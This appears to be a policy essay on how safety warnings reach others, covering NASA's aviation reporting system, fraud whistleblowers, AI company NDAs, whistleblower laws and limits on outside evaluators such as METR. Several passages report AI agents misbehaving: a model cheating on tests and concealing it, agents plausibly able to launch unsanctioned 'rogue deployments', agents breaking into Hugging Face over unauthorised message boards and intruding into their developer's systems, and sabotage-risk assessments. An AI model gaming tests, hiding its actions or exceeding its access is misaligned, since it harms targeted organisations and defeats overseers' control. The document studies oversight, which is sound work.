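On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United shared the story only within the company, and according to NASA, there was then no way to pass it on to TWA and other airlines. TWA was in much the same position as Cedar, the invented developer that used a faulty filter and never heard what its rivals' evaluator had found. Because the cause was a missing channel, the case is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy agreements, but it does show that a warning can fail to reach a rival even when lives depend on it.

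The crash led NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The FAA regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. It asked NASA to receive the reports because, as it said in a statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA funds the system and provides the protection from penalties, and NASA runs it.

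NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, describes how a report moves through it:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, dispatcher or member of the cabin crew files a report online or by post. It can describe an incident or simply a hazard that someone noticed.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are themselves experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they see a hazard that someone should fix, they can send out an alert with the identifying details removed.
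3. They choose some reports for fuller analysis and combine those about the same event. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a point, which is possible because the name is still attached at this stage.
4. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter. It returns the top strip of the form, which has the name and the date of receipt on it, and keeps no copy.
5. The anonymous record goes into a database that anyone can search, and NASA destroys the original report.

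The returned strip proves that the reporter filed in time to get immunity. The FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet its conditions. They must have reported within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence or qualifications. It therefore rewards people for admitting honest mistakes and near misses.

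NASA sends alerts to whoever has the authority to fix the problem, such as an airport or an FAA office. It issues an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones, and discusses some of each in a monthly call with the FAA and others. NASA cannot order anyone to act. In 2023, after one notice, Los Angeles airport said that it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for part of the taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and began correcting them.

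NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. More recently, *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, reported over 10,000 a month, with more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since the start. From 2014 to 2023, people filed about 928,000 reports and NASA issued 1,556 alerts, or roughly one for every 600 reports. A clearinghouse for AI incidents might likewise have to pay experts to read many routine reports for each warning it sends.

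Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how common a danger is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify them. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became safer. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the reporting system has no comparison group. Its figures show that people use it and that some alerts lead to repairs, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

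For AI, the most useful feature of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is probably that one body receives reports and a different body punishes. People with something to fear from the regulator have kept reporting for almost fifty years, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. An AI scheme could copy this separation, and later proposals try to.

Immunity like the FAA's would protect an engineer at an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. A pilot who makes a mistake fears the FAA, which can promise not to use its own powers. The engineer is more likely to fear her employer, which could still dismiss her or sue her under an NDA even if a regulator promised not to fine her. Immunity would be more useful to a developer that might itself face a penalty, but on the FAA's terms it would not cover a developer that knowingly broke the rules by releasing a model with a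 serious fault.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Removing a name hides a pilot among many thousands of others. If only five AI developers could have had a certain incident, an outsider with no other information has a one-in-five chance of guessing the right one. The technical details that would help the other four could also help identify it. A public database that described how people got past models' safeguards could help others do the same, so an AI version would probably need to restrict access to part of its database.

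### Who exposes corporate fraud

Most reports to the aviation system come from people who made a mistake or noticed a hazard, so the system is a poor guide to what happens when an insider wants to reveal something the company wants to hide. Fraud is a closer comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined how fraud came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004.

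They started with lawsuits by shareholders, removed those that looked frivolous and were left with 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Strictly, these are alleged frauds, since they were settled without a verdict. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had first brought the matter to light. In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board. The other 152 had no dominant source:

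| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator | 7% |

Financial analysts, shareholders and lawyers accounted for most of the rest. Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch fraud, together exposed fewer than one case in five. Employees did better partly because they came across the evidence in the course of their work, with little or no extra effort. Their true share may be higher, since some could have secretly tipped off a journalist. The data don't include frauds that nobody exposed.

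The study also gives a rough real-world value for p, which in the model of the client-paid evaluator is the probability that the evaluator loses the client because of a warning. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14 to 15% of auditors of fraudulent companies who had not exposed the fraud. Exposing a fraud did not bring auditors significantly more new clients. Auditors exposed only about 16 of the frauds, so these figures are imprecise, and companies may have had other reasons to change auditors, but the difference is in the direction the model predicts. An AI evaluator would probably have more to lose, because it has fewer potential clients to replace the one that leaves.

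Employees who spoke out fared worse. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Many others hid their identity (the manuscript gives the share as 45% in one place and 37% in another). Several said they would not speak out again. These employees had decided that speaking out was worth the risk, so those who kept quiet may have expected even worse.

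Money seems to influence whether employees expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. In the sample's three settled cases under the Act, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues checked whether healthcare's heavy regulation or flatter hierarchies explained it. They also did not find more frivolous lawsuits in healthcare, although the usual objection to rewards is that they encourage such suits.

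This evidence is suggestive but much weaker than a randomised experiment. The percentages imply only about twenty healthcare cases, and factors the researchers did not measure may make healthcare workers more willing to speak up.

Legal protection against dismissal did not visibly increase fraud reporting by employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, protected employees who reported fraud. Afterwards, the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18% to 13%. Part of the fall could reflect other people exposing more frauds, and only a few years of data were available. Protection against dismissal also does not stop colleagues from shunning a whistleblower or other companies from refusing to hire them.

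The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. The Act had banned audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited and had given independent directors the power to hire and fire auditors. Auditors also faced more legal risk after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes, but the rise fits the evidence from Gujarat that auditors report more when management has less control over their income.

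Whistleblower rewards would be difficult to copy for AI. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act gets a share of the money the government recovers, but a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone leaves the government no money to recover. Releasing such a model may not be illegal either. A government could pay fixed rewards instead, but it would need a way to decide which warnings deserve them, and AI has no equivalent of a false invoice that an investigator can compare with the accounts. It would also have to limit rewards to reports made to an office that can keep dangerous details secret, since a reward for publishing them would encourage people to spread methods of attack.

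## Employment contracts: what staff may say, and the laws that protect them

Staff at AI developers can come across evidence of danger at work, but their contracts may forbid them to talk about it. Most of the laws that override such contracts protect only people who report a violation of law. The best-documented of these contracts are the exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

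The agreements restricted departing employees in two ways and backed both restrictions with a financial threat.

The first restriction was a lifelong non-disparagement clause, according to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, whose account appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, adds that signatories could not do anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. That would cover a factual safety warning even if it contained no criticism.

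The second was the ban on revealing the agreement itself, so outsiders had no reason to discount a former employee's silence.

The threat concerned vested equity, the share in a company that employees have already earned as part of their pay. OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel this equity if a former employee refused to sign or later broke the terms. Business Insider reported that a Californian employment lawyer called such a threat "egregious and unusual". Some staff had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

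Much of the clauses' force came from the threat to employees' equity. To enforce an ordinary NDA, an employer has to sue, which takes time and draws attention to whatever the employee said, and the court may refuse to help. An employer can cancel equity without suing, and the former employee would then have to sue to get it back. AIWI thinks the non-disparagement terms may not have been legally valid, but testing this in court could have cost an employee most of her savings.

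Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign, left OpenAI in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed his refusal in a comment on the forum LessWrong, and said that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Vox published Piper's investigation on 17 May. OpenAI had apparently used the agreements since 2017. AIWI quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that nobody had heard of them before because everyone else had signed and so could not talk.

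OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed the company to take back vested equity. His signature shows that he approved the documents, though he may not have read every clause.

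OpenAI confirmed in a memo to current and former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity. It also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the clause, except where the obligation was mutual. It did not release anyone from the confidentiality terms they had accepted on joining, which are the most likely to cover an unpublished test result. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed exit agreements, and five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

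The release made some difference. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to consider their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of abandoning its non-profit roots (Fortune, 2025). The old clause would have barred anyone who had signed it from making the brief's arguments. But the brief was about the company's structure and mission, and revealed no hidden test results.

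Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used such terms in severance agreements. In July 2024, after a public discussion of these agreements, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms since 1 June. He said that Anthropic would not enforce the existing terms and that people who had signed them were free to say that they had.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

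OpenAI whistleblowers filed complaints with the SEC in June 2024, and their lawyers sent its chair a letter on 1 July. Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, listed the four violations that the letter alleges. She worked for the law firm that wrote it, so hers is the complainants' account:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
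- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

Staff also had to tell the company about their communications with regulators, according to the letter as Nicodemus summarised it.

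The complaint relied mainly on an SEC rule that forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones, and the SEC does not need to show that an agreement silenced someone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form without finding that the form had stopped anyone from reporting.

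The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. Neither the agency nor the company has disclosed any action since. In a letter to Altman that August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many times employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each request. Those figures would show how much the consent requirement had withheld from the government, but they would not include employees who never asked.

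Even complete success at the SEC would have had a limited effect on AI safety. The rule protects people who tell the SEC about securities violations, such as misleading investors about a model's risks, but not an employee who tells a hospital or a newspaper that the model is dangerous.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for broader freedom to speak. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

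1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with all of these and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

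A developer could object that the principles would expose its trade secrets anyway. An employee who says that a safeguard is weak may have to explain how it works, and she may misjudge which details would help a rival. Once she has published a secret, the company cannot make it secret again. Fear of leaks could also lead the company to show its safety work to fewer staff, just as it could with evaluators.

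The letter answers part of this objection. Its third principle excludes trade secrets, and its signatories accept that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Technical details could then go to a regulator in confidence. US law already contains a similar compromise in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

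The fourth principle is harder to defend, because the letter does not say who decides that other processes have failed. If each employee decides for herself, her mistakes harm the company, and also the public if she releases a method of attack. If the company decides, the principle protects nobody. An independent body could decide, but someone would have to set it up first. The trade-secret objection is therefore a good reason to put conditions on publication, but not to stop staff from talking to a regulator.

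OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its statement did not commit the company to the four principles.

### Dangers that break no law

Hilton and colleagues also complained that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. If an engineer finds that a model gives amateurs useful help with a pathogen, and her employer decides to release it anyway, she has no violation to report unless a law forbids the release. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation, so it may not cover her. The trade-secret exception has the same limit. In most of the United States, her employer may then dismiss her for any reason the law does not specifically prohibit.

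Legislators can close this gap by directly protecting reports of danger, or by making it illegal to neglect the danger, so that ordinary whistleblower law applies. California has done some of both. The European Union has made neglect illegal, and the federal bill in Congress would protect reports directly.

**California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. They may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting dangers or violations, or punish them for doing so. This protection applies when the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act, whose duties include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model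 will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with power over the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of staff reports each year, which should give some idea of how often staff use the law.

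SB 53's main weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who finds evidence of such a risk is protected only by the general whistleblower statute. SB 53 also doesn't cover the staff of outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

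Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach that staff may report. The directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed and people who work for contractors and suppliers, so an evaluator's staff should qualify. It also protects companies connected with the person who reports, and it counts early cancellation of a services contract as retaliation. An evaluation firm could therefore use the directive against a client that cancelled its contract because an employee made a report.

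Under European law, a person may report internally or go straight to an authority. They may also go public if the authority does not act within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. They are not liable for breaking an NDA if they meet these conditions and reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. Since November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has had an online channel through which anyone can send it information anonymously. But an employee in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

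Senator Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill defines an "AI violation" to include a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report such problems to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, Congress or someone with authority inside the company, and no contract can waive these rights.

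Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for a year would get $600,000 in doubled pay. This is much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked, so the protection might depend on whether a court counted lost equity as damages. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

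The bill is not yet law. According to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, it is before the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

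Members of the House have put whistleblower provisions into larger bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes an April 2026 bill that combines more than 20 earlier proposals. A June draft would also protect whistleblowers, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, but the draft's most disputed provision would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Disagreement over that provision could delay the whistleblower protections too.

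| | SB 53 (California) | EU rules | Federal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff and connected firms | Employees and independent contractors, current or former |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, neglected dangers and security lapses |
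| Whom they may tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority in the company | The company, authorities and, under conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people with authority in the company |

None of these laws is designed to protect staff who warn affected parties directly. Suppose an engineer learns that her company's AI agent has copied a hospital's patient records and that the company does not plan to tell the hospital. In California, one hospital's records are probably far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 helps her only if the company has also broken the act's own rules. The federal bill might let her tell a regulator. Under EU law, she could tell an authority if the company had breached the AI Act, and perhaps go public, but a private call to the hospital fits none of the directive's channels. In each case,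 the hospital depends on an official to pass the warning on.

### When the evidence is classified

A person with classified evidence has even fewer legal ways to report it. The federal AI bill protects only a "lawful act", which would not include giving classified information to someone without clearance. The EU directive does not change member states' rules on classified information.

The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants who report illegal acts or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In this respect, a government tester has better protection than an engineer at a private developer. If the evidence is classified, the tester cannot take it to the press or to the company's customers, but she can take it to her agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from the agency's head, or to the Office of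 Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. Employees of most government contractors have similar protection when they report dangers to an inspector general or to Congress, with the same limits on classified material.

Staff at intelligence agencies have their own procedure for reporting to Congress. An employee or contractor brings an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. The definition of an urgent concern centres on serious problems in intelligence activities, so a flaw in a commercial AI model might not qualify. Officials can also dispute whether a complaint meets the definition. For weeks in 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings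 with Ukraine, after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern.

An agency can also revoke a whistleblower's security clearance, which usually ends her career in this kind of work. The law forbids agencies to do this in retaliation, but since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions, so she would mostly have to appeal within the executive branch.

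### Company policies and recent dismissals

Most staff concerns never reach a regulator, so a developer's internal policy affects many more cases than the law does. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. The company has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. AIWI's review found that the promise of no retaliation may not be legally binding, and that it is unclear how independent the people who handle reports are from the legal department, human resources and executives.

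AIWI also reports scores from the AI Safety Index, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes. The index checked whether companies state that their NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. A zero means a company has published no such assurance, but its contracts could still be harmless.

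These scores also don't measure whether staff trust the assurances. The signatures on the "Right to Warn" letter are weak evidence on that question. All four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously, two months after the hotline opened, while the one current Google DeepMind employee gave his name. Five people who chose to sign a protest letter are far too few to represent either company's workforce.

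Even good rules are hard to apply when a company gives another reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

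SB 53 and the federal bill make such disputes easier for employees to win. The employee only has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 probably would not have covered this executive's concerns, since they seem far below its threshold of 50 casualties. The federal bill might have covered them, if a court had accepted that the product posed a substantial and specific danger.

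Reporting to Congress does not guarantee protection from retaliation either. In July 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had fired two employees after they helped a Senate inquiry into child safety (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026). He said Meta had still not fully answered questions from April 2025, including how many employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities and Congress.

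## Evaluators' contracts: who controls what outside testers publish

California's SB 53 does not protect the staff of outside evaluators, and the federal bill that would protect independent contractors is still pending. In the United States, an evaluator's agreement with the developer therefore mostly determines what it may publish about a dangerous model. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under NDA and had no right to tell outsiders anything. Some later agreements let evaluators publish conclusions without the developer's approval, though developers have generally kept control of the non-public evidence.

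### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators that test models before release. An evaluator may publish its results if the publication is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using them.

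Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on when the evaluator proposes to publish. Once OpenAI releases a model, results from the released version are no longer confidential on this ground, although the clause still requires approval. Results from other versions stay confidential until OpenAI releases those versions. This affects some of the most informative tests, because evaluators of biological and cyber risks also test versions with fewer safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities. If OpenAI cancelled a release because of an alarming result, that result would stay confidential too. The public would not be using the model, but OpenAI's staff might be, and another developer could be about to release one with the same fault.

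The excerpts also make the terms of the agreement confidential. They exempt from confidentiality any information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it rightfully gets from someone else. One excerpt, apparently written for academic researchers, lets them publish results from generally available versions without approval. It also ends the duty of confidence two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. A time limit like this could let developers fix problems privately and still let evaluators warn the public later, but two years is a long time in AI. METR evaluated GPT-4o in August 2024 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than two years later.

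None of the published clauses makes an exception that lets an evaluator warn others about an urgent danger. If Alder, the invented developer with the faulty filter, had used these terms, its evaluator would have needed Alder's agreement to warn Cedar about a fault it found before release.

OpenAI defends these terms by saying that NDAs let it share information it would otherwise withhold, and that its review protects confidentiality and factual accuracy. It cites reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. It also offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results. A fixed payment removes the most obvious reason to please the client, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

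OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluation reports state which claim the test supports, which version of the system the evaluator tested, and what could have distorted the result. OpenAI wants industry standards to require this detail, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but the playbook does not say who decides whether a concern is justified. Following the playbook would make published reports easier to judge, but would not give evaluators any new right to publish.

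### How approval has worked

METR (2026) began its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by stating that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". According to a footnote, the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

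METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, and noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI allowed publication, which is some evidence that it kept to the informal understanding. However, readers see only the reports that developers approve, so published reports can't show how often developers block publication. An informal understanding is also least reliable when a finding is very damaging, because that is when the developer gains most from using its legal right to block publication.

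METR's report on GPT-5, from August 2025, had a similar note. Sato, who worked on that report, later listed what METR had removed from it:

- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", a set of statements that METR had asked OpenAI to make about the model;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI.

He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this helps readers more than a bare statement that redactions took place, because it shows what kind of material is missing. Here they might reasonably want the wording of the checklist, since they can't tell whether OpenAI gave a plain assurance or a weaker one with several qualifications.

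### Vouching for text the public cannot see

An evaluator can also read the redacted text and tell the public whether it matters. METR did this in October 2025 for Anthropic's report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 would commit sabotage, for example by secretly undermining the company's work. METR read the unredacted version and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

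Anthropic made its case mainly with information it then published, plus a small amount of text it planned to withhold. METR commented on what kind of text this was and whether withholding it was appropriate on balance. For example, Anthropic told METR how much effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) had increased from one model to the next. Anthropic argued partly that the new models were a continuation of earlier ones, and a very large increase would have weakened that argument. A rival could learn something from the exact figure, so METR checked it on the public's behalf.

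METR also asked Anthropic for assurances about the models, sent written follow-up questions and interviewed employees. One follow-up question helped Anthropic discover an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and said its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

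This kind of assurance therefore protects well against error and against redactions that only spare the company embarrassment, but much less well against deliberate deception. Its value also depends on the reviewer, whom the developer chooses. A lenient reviewer could vouch for almost anything.

The practice has continued. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, part of a broader risk report in May, and two parts of the next risk report in October and November.

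### A report without a company veto

METR got more freedom to publish in a project that covered four developers at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. The process had several steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them.
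2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but told them that the draft was a notice and not a request for approval.

The companies could therefore withhold facts but could not veto the report, even though one of its conclusions was uncomfortable for all four of them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents did not have the means to make such deployments highly robust.

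The companies may have found the report easier to accept because it did not single any of them out. They could have their information anonymised, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. A regulator can learn from the report that the industry has a problem, but a hospital that uses one company's agents can't learn much from it about whether that company's controls are worse than the others'.

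METR also acknowledged that a company could leave the project for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and that METR would not announce the departure. If a fifth developer had joined and then left after reading an unfavorable private report, readers would have seen a report on four companies and no sign of the fifth. This is the same problem as an NDA whose existence is secret, and publishing the list of participants at the start would solve it. A company that left would then have to explain why, although some companies might refuse to join on those terms.

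METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not disclose the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it admitted that its need for good relations with the companies influenced which redactions it contested.

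These terms did not become standard. A month later, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under terms that required OpenAI's approval. METR did run a second risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

METR takes no payment from developers for this work, although it accepts free access to models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore has something like the independent income that pollution auditors received in the Gujarat experiment. But the factories in that experiment had to accept the auditor assigned to them, whereas METR can do its work only if developers give it access.

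### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

The parties agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had recently proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was sensible, but its answer could move some of the blame from OpenAI to the people who designed the test.

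The agreement excluded many other questions:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The scope also excluded assessing whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. This was probably the most important question for other companies that might have been targets.

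OpenAI also restricted the dates to between 26 June and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives 7 to 13 July, the period that nearly all the evidence covers. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the system the agents used as a message board, and the end date because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

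Within these limits, access improved as the work went on. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' activity. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. An evaluator that documents the limits of its access may therefore gain more access, since a developer that wants a credible report has a reason to reduce those limits.

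The outside testers never got to question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was part of a general tightening of safeguards that summer, when, according to Forlini, the company also began to monitor agents' reasoning and actions more closely and to isolate models more strictly in testing. Deactivating and encrypting the model made another break-in less likely, but it also prevented outsiders from experimenting on it to find out why it had behaved as it did.

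OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained over 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the top of the report, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after comments from OpenAI. By contrast, METR had said two months earlier that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report had not changed that report's tone.

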